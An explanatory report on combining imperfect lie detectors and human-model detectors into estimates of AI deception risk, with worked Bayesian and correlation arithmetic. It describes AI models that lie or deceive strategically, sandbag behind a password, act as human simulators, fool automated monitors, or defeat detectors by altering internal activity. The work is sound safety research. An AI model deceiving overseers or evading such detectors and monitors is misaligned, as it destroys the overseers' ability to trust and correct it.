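# Combining imperfect detectors of deception and of human modelling into an estimate of AI safety

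## Lie detection, human-model detection and the question of combining them

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a trained model's internal quantities stand for and how they lead to its output. Safety researchers hope, among other things, that it will help them find out whether an AI system is deceiving the people who build and use it. Two kinds of tool could help with this. A lie detector scores how likely a model's statement is to be a lie, and a human-model detector reports whether a system contains a model of what people know, believe, want or will do. Both make mistakes. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Evan Murphy worked through seven best-case scenarios for interpretability, most of which assumed a tool that works perfectly, and then asked how much of the benefit would survive if the tools fell short. One combination he proposed for study was good but imperfect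 lie detection together with detection of human modelling. He left open whether the two would provide enough of the benefit of a perfect tool.

### The two scenarios

In the first scenario, researchers study many neural networks in deceptive situations and find a pattern of internal activity that is reliably present when a model lies. Murphy guessed that a model honestly reporting a fact should show activity in whatever part of it represents the world, while a lying model might show extra activity in circuitry it otherwise uses for fiction or hypotheticals. Developers could then ask a system about its goals and use the pattern to check that it answered sincerely.

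Even a perfect detector of this kind would only test what a model says. It could not make the model answer the one question that matters, and the model could still deliberately mislead with a true statement or give a false answer that it believes.

The second scenario starts from proposals to keep advanced AI from learning about people. A system that works on protein folding or theorem proving, and has no picture of how people think, has little to manipulate them with. In the weak form of the scenario, interpretability shows only whether a system models humans. In the strong form, researchers can read the content of the model and could check, for example, that a system has no detailed knowledge of human cognitive biases that its task does not require. The weak form suits a system that should contain no model of humans. An assistant has to model its users to be useful, so only the strong form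 is informative there. Murphy thought the weak form quite achievable, though he also worried that knowledge of people might not be separable from knowledge of the world. Someone who asks for a mass transit design, for example, has already revealed a good deal about the people who will use it.

A system that deceives on purpose needs some model of its target. Detecting that model should therefore provide information about deception that a lie detector does not, which is the reason for combining the two.

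Murphy objected to relying on lie detection alone because a detector with 99% accuracy, though an impressive achievement, might still leave too much risk. If the missing 1% consists of undetected lies, a system that tells a thousand lies gets ten past the detector. How much that matters depends on what the lies are about, and ten is a lot if they concern the system's plans for its own deployment. The undetected lies also may not be random, since a capable system might alter its internal activity to defeat the tool.

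Later writers mostly no longer expect a perfect tool. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argues that without a substantial breakthrough, neither interpretability nor the study of outward behaviour offers a highly reliable safeguard against systems far more intelligent than people. He recommends a portfolio of imperfect defences, in which interpretability can supply a "de-correlated signal", meaning one whose mistakes differ from those of the other tools. If he is right, developers will face Murphy's partial case.

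### Lies and deception

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition, on which a lie is a false statement by someone who believes it to be false. Applying this to a model requires a sense of "believes" that can be checked. As a working definition, a model believes a statement is false if the statement contradicts what the model otherwise treats as true, for instance in its answer to the same question when nothing in the prompt encourages lying. A model trained to call the sky green therefore lies only if it still treats the sky as blue. It might instead have come to treat the sky as green, or have learned a reflex that involves no belief about the sky's colour.

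The definition of lying does not require an intent to mislead, but strategic deception does. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define it as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Their example is a poker player who bluffs by raising on a poor hand to mislead the opponent. The player need not say anything false. An actor on stage says many false things without deceiving anyone. A lie detector can therefore work as designed and still miss a bluff or flag a performance.

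Smith and his co-authors contrast the poker player with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The owner ends up with a false belief, but the dog may have learned that whining opens doors without any idea of what the owner believes. The whine sounds the same in either case, so evidence about whether the dog models its owner would help to distinguish deception from a learned habit.

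### How detectors work and how researchers score them

Black-box methods for detecting deception use only a model's input and output text. Nanda lists several. A second model can read the first one's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and look for suspicious intent. Researchers can ask many copies of a model the same question, without letting the copies coordinate, and look for inconsistencies. They can also build a honeypot, a situation that tempts the model to reveal its goals.

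White-box methods correspond to the X-ray. They read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for using them, which is that a model's output may look harmless while the reasoning behind it is not.

Their instrument, the probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results,

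score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b,

where the a's are the activations, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a flag. To find the weights, the researchers need labelled examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used one set in which contrasting instructions told the model to be honest or deceptive, and another of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. A sniffer dog learns its job in a similar way, from suitcases whose contents the trainer knows. It can also learn the wrong thing. If the trainer always wraps the drugs in the same tape, the dog may end up searching for tape.

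Researchers can test a detector on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Cooney and colleagues trained one to assume that its user is a woman and to deny making that assumption. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery, the model puts the participle and the adjective in the feminine. When the user asks whether it believes them to be male or female, it replies that it has no information about their gender. This model is convenient for testing both lie detectors and human-model detectors, because it lies about a belief it holds about a human.

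Suppose the dog now sniffs 1,000 suitcases, 10 of which contain drugs. The base rate, the share of all suitcases that contain drugs, is 1%. The dog alerts on 9 of the 10 suitcases with drugs, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, is 90%, and the other 10% are misses. It leaves 891 of the 990 clean suitcases alone, so its specificity, the share of clean cases it doesn't flag, is also 90%, and the other 10% are false alarms. For a lie detector, the real cases are lies and the clean cases are honest statements. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the base rate, but the share of alerts that are false does. In this example, 99 of the dog's 108 alerts are false.

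Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading when the base rate is low, because even a useless lie detector can score 99%. Similarly, a dog that never alerts would be right about 990 suitcases in 1,000 if only 10 held contraband. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 90% for the working dog and 50% for the one that never alerts.

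All these figures assume a fixed threshold for what counts as an alert, but AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") does not need one. It is the probability that the dog is more excited by a random suitcase with drugs than by a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 means chance, and 1 means that the dog ranks every drug suitcase above every clean one. A high AUROC shows that a good threshold may exist, but not that anyone has found it or that it will stay good on future suitcases.

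The likelihood ratio of a result is how many times more probable that result is if the case is positive than if it is not. The dog alerts on 90% of suitcases with drugs and 10% of those without, so an alert has a likelihood ratio of 9. Two detectors are conditionally independent if, once we know whether a suitcase contains drugs, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. The dog and the X-ray lose this independence if a smuggler finds a tin that blocks both smell and X-rays, because they then miss the same suitcases. The same happens to a lie detector and a human-model detector if a single disguise works against both.

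### One statement, one conversation, one system

A detector's result can apply to a single statement, a conversation or a whole system, and a good result for one does not necessarily hold for the others.

If a lie detector wrongly flags 2% of honest statements and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation of fifty honest statements is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Judging a whole conversation therefore requires a rule for combining the scores of its statements. Flagging every conversation that contains a suspicious statement catches a single lie, but produces more false alarms as conversations get longer. Averaging the scores limits false alarms, but may hide a single lie among many honest statements. Neither rule helps when a conversation deceives without containing a lie, as when an estate agent answers every question about the roof truthfully but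 keeps the buyer out of the cellar.

A claim about a system is broader still, because it covers statements the system has not yet made, in situations nobody has tried. A model that deceives only in response to a particular trigger can pass any number of tests that lack the trigger. Cooney and colleagues add that it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal but is not aware enough of it to report it. Everything such a model says about itself could be honest, in which case an accurate lie detector would not flag any of those statements.

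Measuring a model's overall tendency to lie can also be easier than judging whether a particular answer is a lie. Smith and colleagues discuss the MASK benchmark, whose designers presented it as a measure of how prone a model is to lie. Other researchers have since used it to evaluate deception detectors, which requires a correct label on each answer. If some lies are labelled honest and some honest answers are labelled lies, the errors can cancel out in an average, but the labels on those answers are still wrong.

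The two tools Murphy pairs work at different levels. A lie detector scores a single statement, while the weak form of human-model detection gives one yes-or-no answer for the entire system, so it cannot help separate the system's lies from its honest statements. At most, it changes the base rate, meaning how suspicious one should be before reading any of them. For a chatbot trained on human writing and built to talk to people, the answer would almost certainly be yes and would hardly change even the base rate. The strong form could provide evidence about an individual statement, for instance that the model represented the user as ignorant of a fact and used this in choosing its words.

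### What an overall estimate of safety can mean

People who ask for an overall estimate may want a probability, a rate or a decision.

The aim of combining detectors is to estimate the probability that a system is deceptive, given everything they have reported. Cooney and colleagues describe a "strong hope" of roughly this sort for lie detectors, which is that they would support, with a probability of at least 95%, claims such as that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Calculating such a figure requires a starting probability as well as good detectors. A customs service can get one by counting how many past suitcases held contraband. Nobody has a set of highly capable systems already sorted into deceptive and honest, so the starting probability has to be a judgement, and careful people may differ on it.

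A deception rate is how often a system deceives, usually given as an upper bound. Suppose a perfect detector finds no deception in 3,000 conversations drawn at random from a system's ordinary use. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the probability of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. This calculation needs no starting probability, but it assumes that future use will resemble the sample, and a system that waits for the right opportunity to deceive would violate that assumption. If the detector misses some deception, the bound is looser. The bound also doesn't measure how serious the deception is. A system that flatters its users once in ten conversations has a far higher rate than one that sabotages a single experiment in a million, but may well be safer.

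Whether to deploy the system for a given use depends on the detectors, the harm a mistake would do and the other safeguards in place. A 2% probability of deception might be tolerable in a system that translates menus but not in one that runs a power station. Nanda defines reliability by outcome, and tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A lie detector with a much lower sensitivity could form part of a system of safeguards that meets that standard, if the other safeguards stop what it misses. This is close to Cooney and colleagues' "weak hope", under which a lie detector is one auditing tool among many and is useful even if it detects general misbehaviour rather than lying specifically.

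For a given decision, one kind of error can also be more acceptable than the other. A developer could still rely on a test that almost never passes a deceptive system but fails many sound ones, though they would have to discard more systems and repeat more training. A test that rarely fails sound systems but passes many deceptive ones would cause little extra work and give little protection. Developers who have to defend such a choice increasingly write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Detector results serve as evidence for particular steps in the argument, and developers have to state which of the three estimates each step relies on.

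## Why a system's model of humans bears on whether it deceives

A short argument connects the two detectors:

1. Strategic deception aims at a false belief in someone's mind.
2. A system cannot aim at a belief without representing the person as having beliefs, which may differ from the facts.
3. Therefore, a system with no model of humans cannot strategically deceive them.

The first premise follows from the definition of strategic deception. The second is familiar from psychology, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Wimmer and colleagues, who argued in 1983 that deceptive action is a sign of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others. The deceiver has to treat the other person's false belief as a sub-goal. A child who blames the cat for a broken vase wants to escape punishment, and can only do so by making the parent believe the cat broke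 it.

*Belief Without Behavior* (2026) builds the same premise into an experiment in which an AI agent may compete with a participant for a reward box. In one condition, the agent acts on its own preferences without considering how the participant will read its behaviour. It heads for the box, and any displeasure it shows when the participant approaches simply expresses a preference. In the other condition, the agent represents what the participant believes and gives misleading cues. The paper stipulates that the agent can't deceive in the first condition, so the experiment illustrates the premise without testing it.

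The argument makes a human model necessary for strategic deception, but not sufficient. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) lists two further requirements: goal-directed behaviour, and situational awareness, meaning that the system represents such things as whether it is in training and whom it is dealing with. Finding a human model is therefore weaker evidence than finding none. If every deceptive system models humans, then

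P(deceptive | models humans) = P(deceptive) / P(models humans).

Suppose 9% of systems are deceptive and 90% model humans. Learning that a system models humans raises the probability that it is deceptive from 9% to 10%. Learning that it does not model humans lowers the probability to zero. The same formula applies to single answers. If 2% of a chatbot's answers are strategically deceptive, and 20% draw on a representation of the user's beliefs, then finding that an answer draws on such a representation raises the probability that it is deceptive from 2% to 10%. The strong form of human-model detection is more informative because fewer cases meet its condition.

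### What the two results would mean together

Suppose both detectors worked perfectly and were applied to the same answer. Suppose also that the human-model detector, in its strong form, detected whether the system used a representation of someone's beliefs in choosing that answer.

| | Human model used | No human model used |
|---|---|---|
| **Lie** | Possible strategic deception; also some performances | A trained reflex or a confusion |
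| **No lie** | Teaching, empathy, fiction; also deception by true statements | Ordinary reporting, or an honest mistake |

A lie is most suspicious when the system chooses it based on what the listener believes. Even then it may be innocent, for instance if the user asked the system to play a villain.

Using a human model without lying is common and mostly desirable. A good teacher works out what a pupil has misunderstood to correct it, a consoling friend considers how the other person feels, and a novelist keeps track of what the reader expects. But the same category includes a poker player's bluff and an estate agent's carefully worded answers about the roof, which can mislead without stating anything false. Hiding information may even be well meant. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) examines whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals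 might keep information from them for their benefit.

A system can lie without modelling humans, because the definition of a lie used here does not require an intent to mislead. Researchers at Anthropic trained the company's Claude model to answer maths questions correctly only if the prompt contained a password. When the password is missing, such a model can give a wrong answer to a sum it is able to do, and it doesn't need to predict what the reader will believe. A model might also treat a claim as true in one context and false in another without detecting the conflict. Because real detectors are imperfect, a lie flag without any sign of human modelling is also a reason to check the lie detector.

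A system that does not model humans cannot deceive strategically, whatever the lie detector reports. If the system does model humans, a detected lie makes deception more likely, but neither a lie nor its absence settles the matter. A teacher and a con artist both represent another person's false belief. To tell them apart, the human-model detector would have to show whether the system used that representation to choose an answer that would remove the belief or one that would produce it.

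### The case for systems that do not model humans

If the absence of a human model is so informative, developers might try to build systems that lack one. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) asked safety researchers to work more on this, mainly because it would make audits more reliable. Suppose an AI system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and human reviewers find the design convincing. Their approval is better evidence that the design is good if the system modelled only transit than if it also modelled the reviewers.

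To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of the designs the system might submit are good, and reviewers approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. Now suppose the system has learned what reviewers look for and can make its bad designs look just as good, so reviewers approve 90% of those too. An approved design now has only a 50% chance of being good. The likelihood ratio of an approval has fallen from 9 to 1, although the reviewers are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. As the student's marks improve, they become weaker evidence of how well the student knows the subject.

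Kumar and Garrabrant apply the same reasoning to anything a system might do that people would disapprove of, such as hiding its activities or breaking into secure systems. A good model of human psychology helps a system predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook. They also think that a small design change could turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them, which matters because developers make errors.

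In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal along these lines called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use interpretability tools to check that it was not reasoning about anything outside that sandbox. The weak form of human-model detection would be enough for the part of this check that concerns people. Hubinger thought such a system could be very valuable, for instance in protein folding, but he saw several drawbacks. The system could not do work that depends on understanding people. It also could not help align other AI systems with human wishes, since its own safety would depend on not reasoning about humans. And a model that reasons only about its sandbox might still create another model that reasons about things outside it.

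By 2021 Garrabrant preferred a different reason for avoiding human models. In a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, he argued that overseers might learn to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, and could then forbid thoughts about people. Once a system has legitimate reasons to think about people, overseers would have to distinguish legitimate modelling from manipulation, and Garrabrant saw no hope of doing that reliably. Shah agreed that this was harder but was much more optimistic about oversight. Their disagreement matters for combining human-model detection with lie detection because, if Garrabrant is right, only the weak form of human-model detection will ever be dependable, and that form gives almost no information about an assistant that talks to people all day.

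### Technical tasks carry information about people

The main objection to the approach is that a system can learn about people from almost anything they give it. Kumar and Garrabrant raise this objection themselves, and not only for tasks that obviously involve people, such as transit design. Even abstract puzzles contain traces of their designers, especially puzzles adapted from practical human problems.

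Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, adds that human artefacts reveal which concepts people find natural and how they reason. He compares the plan to hide such information to "security through obscurity", because its safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. Shah preferred to treat human modelling as a scale, and thought that a system's place on it depends mainly on its task, with physics and engineering low and sales and marketing high. On that view, a yes-or-no detector needs a threshold, and it isn't obvious where to set it.

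The best reply is to ask which facts about people a system used for a particular output, instead of requiring that it know nothing about people. A transit design should depend on where people live and how far they are willing to walk, but not on which pages of a long proposal the reviewers tend to skim. These are all facts about humans, but only using the last one makes the reviewers' approval less informative.

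This reply requires the strong form of detection, and it leaves some hard cases. For example, a designer ought to know that passengers dislike changing trains. The reviewers are passengers too, so the same fact helps the system predict what they will approve. Even if a detector found that the system was using its representation of this fact, that alone would not show whether the system was using it for the design or for the presentation.

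### The human simulator

So far, this report has treated human modelling as evidence about capability, because a system without it lacks something that strategic deception requires. Human modelling can also be evidence about how a system arrives at its answers, and therefore about its honesty. The clearest case comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which imagines an AI system that guards a diamond.

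The system operates a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People then choose actions whose predicted footage looks good. But some action sequences replace the diamond in the vault with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage looks just as good. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict this footage correctly, so it has the information that the diamond is gone.

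An obvious remedy is to add a second part, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers would train the reporter on simple cases, where people can be confident about what happened, and hope it stays honest in complicated ones. Christiano and his co-authors describe two quite different reporters this training could produce.

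- **The direct translator** takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every position in space, the translator finds the position of the diamond and reports that it is in a robber's bag.
- **The human simulator** takes only the actions and the footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. If the footage shows a convincing fake, it answers that the diamond is safe.

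On the simple cases people reach the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers and training favours neither. But if the people who label the cases sometimes make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because its answers reproduce those mistakes.

Better labels are of limited help. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, deliberately exploits one of a hundred known weaknesses in the camera software, and labels the cases correctly. An observer who didn't think of that weakness would be fooled, so training would penalise a reporter that imitates the observer. But training could still produce a reporter that imitates a more thorough person who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter gets every such case right and fails only when the system uses an attack that no human would understand, which is when people most need an honest answer.

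A human simulator that reports a safe diamond, when the predictor has already accounted for the theft, is lying in the sense used here, and it is using a model of a human mind. It therefore falls in the same cell of the table as strategic deception. But it may be giving the answer a person would give because training rewarded that, without trying to deceive anyone. For someone relying on the answer, the result is much the same.

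In this case a human-model detector could reveal something that a perfect lie detector would miss. As long as the questions are easy, all of the simulator's answers are true, so the lie detector has nothing to flag. If the strong form of human-model detection could show that the answers depend on a prediction of what a person would conclude, developers would have a warning before the first false answer. Finding information about humans in the system would not be enough, because the translator also has to know what people mean by "the diamond is in the room". The detector would need to distinguish a representation of what people mean from a representation of what they would believe on the available evidence.

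The amount of human modelling elsewhere in the system also matters. According to *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, predicting human answers is an especially natural thing for a system to learn if its main task already involves predicting humans, presumably because it can reuse its existing model of them. Christiano accepts that hiding information about humans would block this shortcut, but points out that the training answers may reveal enough about how people see the world for the system to build a simulator from scratch. He prefers methods that would still work if the system had a good model of humans. A system that starts without a human model is therefore less likely to become a simulator, but a developer would have to check again after training it to answer questions.

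### Misleading people without a model of them

This section's opening argument applies only to strategic deception. A process that doesn't model anyone's mind can also give people false beliefs. A moth coloured like bark fools birds without any idea of what they see. Its colouring evolved because birds ate the moths they noticed.

*Observation Interference* cites experiments in which models learned to mislead people because training rewarded answers that people rated highly. A model could learn this habit as a reflex, or it could develop a detailed picture of its raters.

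Developers can introduce this kind of selection by hand. Kumar and Garrabrant describe a team that tests a system, rejects its output when a reviewer finds a fault, modifies the system and tries again. Over many rounds, this process favours systems whose faults the reviewers don't notice, even if no version of the system contains a model of a reviewer. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the pressure from a system that itself searches for outputs people will approve, because it acts less often. It can still produce a misleading system that passes a perfect human-model detector.

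It seems better to define a human model narrowly, so that a learned regularity about approval, such as that confident answers get better ratings, doesn't count as one. Such a regularity does, in a sense, represent something about the raters, and counting it would save the necessary condition. But then almost every system trained on human ratings would model humans, and in practice no one would find a system without a human model. Under the narrower definition, the argument rules out planned deception but not other misleading behaviour. Planned deception is arguably worse, because a system that plans can adapt when reviewers change their methods, unlike one acting on a reflex.

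Two gaps remain even for planned deception. First, if an automated monitor stands between a system and its overseers, the system could mislead the overseers by learning to fool the monitor. This would require a model of the monitor, but not of the people who read its reports. Second, a system might acquire a human model after the test. Shah was mostly persuaded that a somewhat superhuman science system that knew little about people could not carry out a successful betrayal. He was much more worried about systems far beyond that level, because such a system might seek resources, learn about people quickly as part of learning about the world, and then turn on them. A clean result therefore applies only to the system at the time of the test, and developers would have to repeat the test if the system goes on learning.

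### Whether an intention has a mechanism to find

Even where the argument holds, a detector has to find the system's model of humans inside the network. Researchers writing on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argued in 2025 that this is harder than it seems. Nobody has yet shown in general how descriptions of a system as an agent, which use words such as "believes" and "intends", relate to interpretability's descriptions of the computations that produce its output. The researchers expected that without such an account, even much more progress on interpretability would not produce a reliable deception detector.

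An agent's state is easier to detect when it corresponds to a single internal quantity. For example, some models seem to have one direction in their activations that reliably triggers a refusal, so reading that direction amounts to reading the decision to refuse. An intention to deceive might instead consist of several simpler states, each with its own mechanism. A network could also store the same belief in several overlapping ways and use a different one depending on how someone phrases the question.

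The most awkward possibility is that no particular part of the network corresponds to the belief. A chess program that searches through possible continuations "knows" that one move is better than another, but that knowledge lies in the whole search, not in any single component. The researchers cite the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor who sees all of a university's buildings and then asks where the university is. Someone who has examined every component of a network and still wants to find the deception may be making the same mistake.

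They propose breaking strategic deception into capacities that might be easier to locate, including modelling users, modelling the world, modelling the system itself, pursuing long-term goals and hiding reasoning. This supports pairing the two detectors, since a system's model of what the user believes is a more definite thing to look for than deception. Looking only for accurate beliefs about people would not be enough, however, because a system can act on a wrong prediction about them, so a deceiver may have quite a poor model of its target.

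How serious the problem is depends partly on what a belief is. On a representational view, a system believes something only if it contains an explicit representation of it, so a good enough detector could in principle find every belief. Smith and colleagues adopt a functional view, on which a system has a belief if attributing it makes sense of the system's behaviour. They add that language models' beliefs change with context far more than those of people or animals. On the functional view, a system could act on what its users believe without containing anything a detector would recognise as a representation of those beliefs.

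This makes the most useful result in the table, that a system has no human model, difficult to establish. If a detector finds a human model in use, researchers can test the finding, for example by altering the representation and seeing whether the system's answers change. If it finds none, the system may have no human model, or it may have one in a form the detector cannot read. The argument rules out strategic deception only in the first case, so a developer who relies on a negative result also needs evidence that the detector would have found a human model if there had been one.

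## How errors cancel or compound when two detectors are combined

What we can conclude from two detectors together depends on how often each one errs and whether they err on the same cases. Developers usually know neither for highly capable systems, and the next section covers that situation. To make the arithmetic easier to follow, the example here uses the same invented error rates throughout.

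An assistant gives 10,000 answers, and 5% of them are strategically deceptive. A lie detector flags 80% of the deceptive answers and 5% of the honest ones. A human-model detector of the strong form flags 90% of the deceptive answers but also 40% of the honest ones, since many honest answers also draw on what the user believes. Both detectors are scored on whether they identify deceptive answers, so if the lie detector passes a true but misleading statement, that counts as a miss.

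### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the probability that an answer is deceptive (D) once a detector has produced a result r:

P(D | r) = P(r | D) · P(D) / P(r).

The same rule holds for honest answers (H). Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(r) and leaves

P(D | r) / P(H | r) = [P(D) / P(H)] × [P(r | D) / P(r | H)].

The fraction on the left is the odds of deception after the result. It equals the odds before the result multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

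In the example, the odds of deception before any test are 0.05/0.95, or 1 to 19. The lie detector gives a clean result for 20% of deceptive answers and 95% of honest ones, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of 0.011, so the chance of deception falls from 5% to 1.1%. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16 and raises the chance from 5% to 46%.

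The human-model detector's result then updates these new odds. Strictly, its likelihood ratio has to come from answers on which the lie detector gave the same result as it did here, because the two detectors may tend to agree. If they are conditionally independent, the developer can use the ordinary ratios of 0.10/0.60 = 0.17 for a clean result and 0.90/0.40 = 2.25 for a flag. Two clean results then lower the chance of deception to 0.18%, and two flags raise it to about 65%.

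| Lie detector | Human-model detector | Deceptive answers | Honest answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance of deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 360 | 190 | 36 | 65% |
| Flag | Clean | 40 | 285 | 2.7 | 12% |
| Clean | Flag | 90 | 3,610 | 0.47 | 2.4% |
| Clean | Clean | 10 | 5,415 | 0.035 | 0.18% |

The human-model detector has a lower balanced accuracy than the lie detector (75% against 87.5%), and its flags are weak evidence of deception. But its clean results are slightly stronger evidence of honesty than the lie detector's, because it misses half as many deceptive answers. Even when both detectors flag an answer, the answer is honest a third of the time.

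### Which answers to flag

A developer selecting answers for review could flag an answer when either detector fires, or only when both do. If the detectors err independently, flagging when either fires gives a sensitivity of 1 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.98 and a specificity of 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57, so reviewers would read 4,575 answers to find 490 deceptive ones. Requiring both to fire gives a sensitivity of 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 and a specificity of 1 − 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.98, so reviewers would read 550 answers to find 360 deceptive ones.

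Medical statisticians call the either rule "believe the positive" and the both rule "believe the negative". *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives limits on the accuracy of each that hold however the tests depend on each other. The either rule's false-alarm rate is at most the sum of the two tests' false-alarm rates, here 45%. The both rule's sensitivity is at least the sum of the two tests' sensitivities minus 100%, here 70%.

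The both rule can also save work. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes clinics that give a second test only to patients who are positive on the first. In the example, the human-model detector would have to examine only the 875 answers that the lie detector flags, but it could not correct the lie detector's 100 misses.

Other rules are possible, but the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that, for a given rate of false alarms, none catches more deceptive answers than flagging answers in order of their likelihood ratio, starting from the highest. A group's likelihood ratio is its share of all deceptive answers divided by its share of all honest ones, so flagging the groups with the highest ratios catches the most deceptive answers for each false alarm. The developer therefore does best by starting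 with the highest ratio and working down until false alarms reach the allowed rate.

In the example, flagging only the first group in the table gives the both rule, adding the second gives the lie detector's verdict alone, and adding the third gives the either rule. Relying on the human-model detector alone breaks this order, because it flags a group with a ratio of 0.47 but not one with a ratio of 2.7. It catches 450 deceptive answers and raises 3,800 false alarms. With the same number of false alarms, the developer could catch about 483 deceptive answers by flagging everything the lie detector flags, plus a random 92% of the answers that only the human-model detector flags.

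How far down the list to flag depends on how bad each kind of error is. A group is worth flagging if missing its deceptive answers would do more harm than needlessly reviewing its honest ones. Answers that only the lie detector flags include 285 honest ones and 40 deceptive ones, so they are worth flagging if a missed deception is at least 7 times as bad as a needless review. For answers that only the human-model detector flags, the threshold is 40 times. Between 7 and 40, the best rule is to follow the lie detector. The human-model detector still changes the probabilities but not any decision, so a developer in that range has little reason to run it.

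### When both detectors miss the same answers

The figure of 0.18% relies on the detectors missing different answers except by chance. Let m₁ and m₂ be their miss rates, 0.20 and 0.10 in the example, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses among deceptive answers. A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. For misses, the covariance is P(both miss) − m₁m₂ and the standard deviations are √(m₁(1−m₁)) and √(m₂(1−m₂)), so

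P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1−m₁)m₂(1−m₂)).

With the numbers of the example this is 0.02 + 0.12ρ. If ρ is 0.3, the joint miss rate rises from 2% to 5.6%.

A developer who knows the two miss rates but nothing about ρ can still put limits on the joint miss rate. The Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, are

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(m₁, m₂).

The upper bound holds because any answer that both detectors miss is one that the better detector misses. In the example, the joint miss rate lies between 0 and 10%. The table treats the detectors' results on honest answers as independent to isolate the effect of shared misses, so an honest answer still gets two clean results 57% of the time.

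| Overlap of misses | ρ | Both miss | Sensitivity, either rule | Sensitivity, both rule | Chance of deception after two clean results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.17 | 0% | 100% | 70% | 0% |
| As under independence | 0 | 2% | 98% | 72% | 0.18% |
| Moderate | 0.3 | 5.6% | 94% | 76% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 0.67 | 10% | 90% | 80% | 0.9% |

A moderate correlation almost triples the remaining chance of deception. With complete overlap, the lie detector misses every deceptive answer that the human-model detector misses, and two clean results leave a 0.9% chance of deception. A clean lie test alone leaves 1.1%, so the human-model test adds almost nothing. A clean human-model test alone leaves 0.87%, and a clean lie test then raises the chance slightly, because every deceptive answer that passes the human-model test also passes the lie test, while 5% of the honest ones fail it.

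Overlap in the detectors' misses helps the both rule, even though it harms the either rule, because detectors that miss the same answers also catch the same answers. Two flags are still about as strong evidence of deception as before, implying a 67% chance of deception at a correlation of 0.3, against 65% under independence. The danger is therefore mostly false reassurance when neither detector flags an answer, which matters because safety estimates are usually used to reassure.

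The second detector is needed only for the deceptive answers that the first has missed, so it may help to look at its performance on those. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* notes that, under positive dependence, a second test is less sensitive among people who were negative on the first. In the example, the human-model detector catches 90% of all deceptive answers. It catches 72% of those that the lie detector missed if the correlation is 0.3, and only 50% if the overlap is complete.

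Fanshawe and colleagues illustrate the effect with a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 patients took twice. The first test caught 9 of the 10 cancers. If the two tests' errors had been independent, counting a patient as positive when either test was positive should have caught 99%. But the repeat also missed the cancer that the first test had missed, so sensitivity stayed at 90%, and the repeat added false alarms for 48 of the 1,299 patients without cancer. Ten cancers are too few to show that repeating the test is useless, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined sensitivity runs from 60% to 98%. Among the patients without cancer, a much larger group, the two results had a correlation of 0.48.

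Repeated readings of the same test are clearly dependent. If a developer read one lie detector's output five times and multiplied the five likelihood ratios, the formula would give a 0.002% chance of deception, when the true figure is still 1.1%. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, it is reasonable to assume that tests are independent only if they rest on different biology, such as an examination of the tissue and a search for the pathogen's genes. A lie probe and a human-model probe that read the same layer of the same network differ less than those two tests do. Dependence is even more likely when some answers are harder to judge than others, for reasons that engineers worked out while studying independent safety checks.

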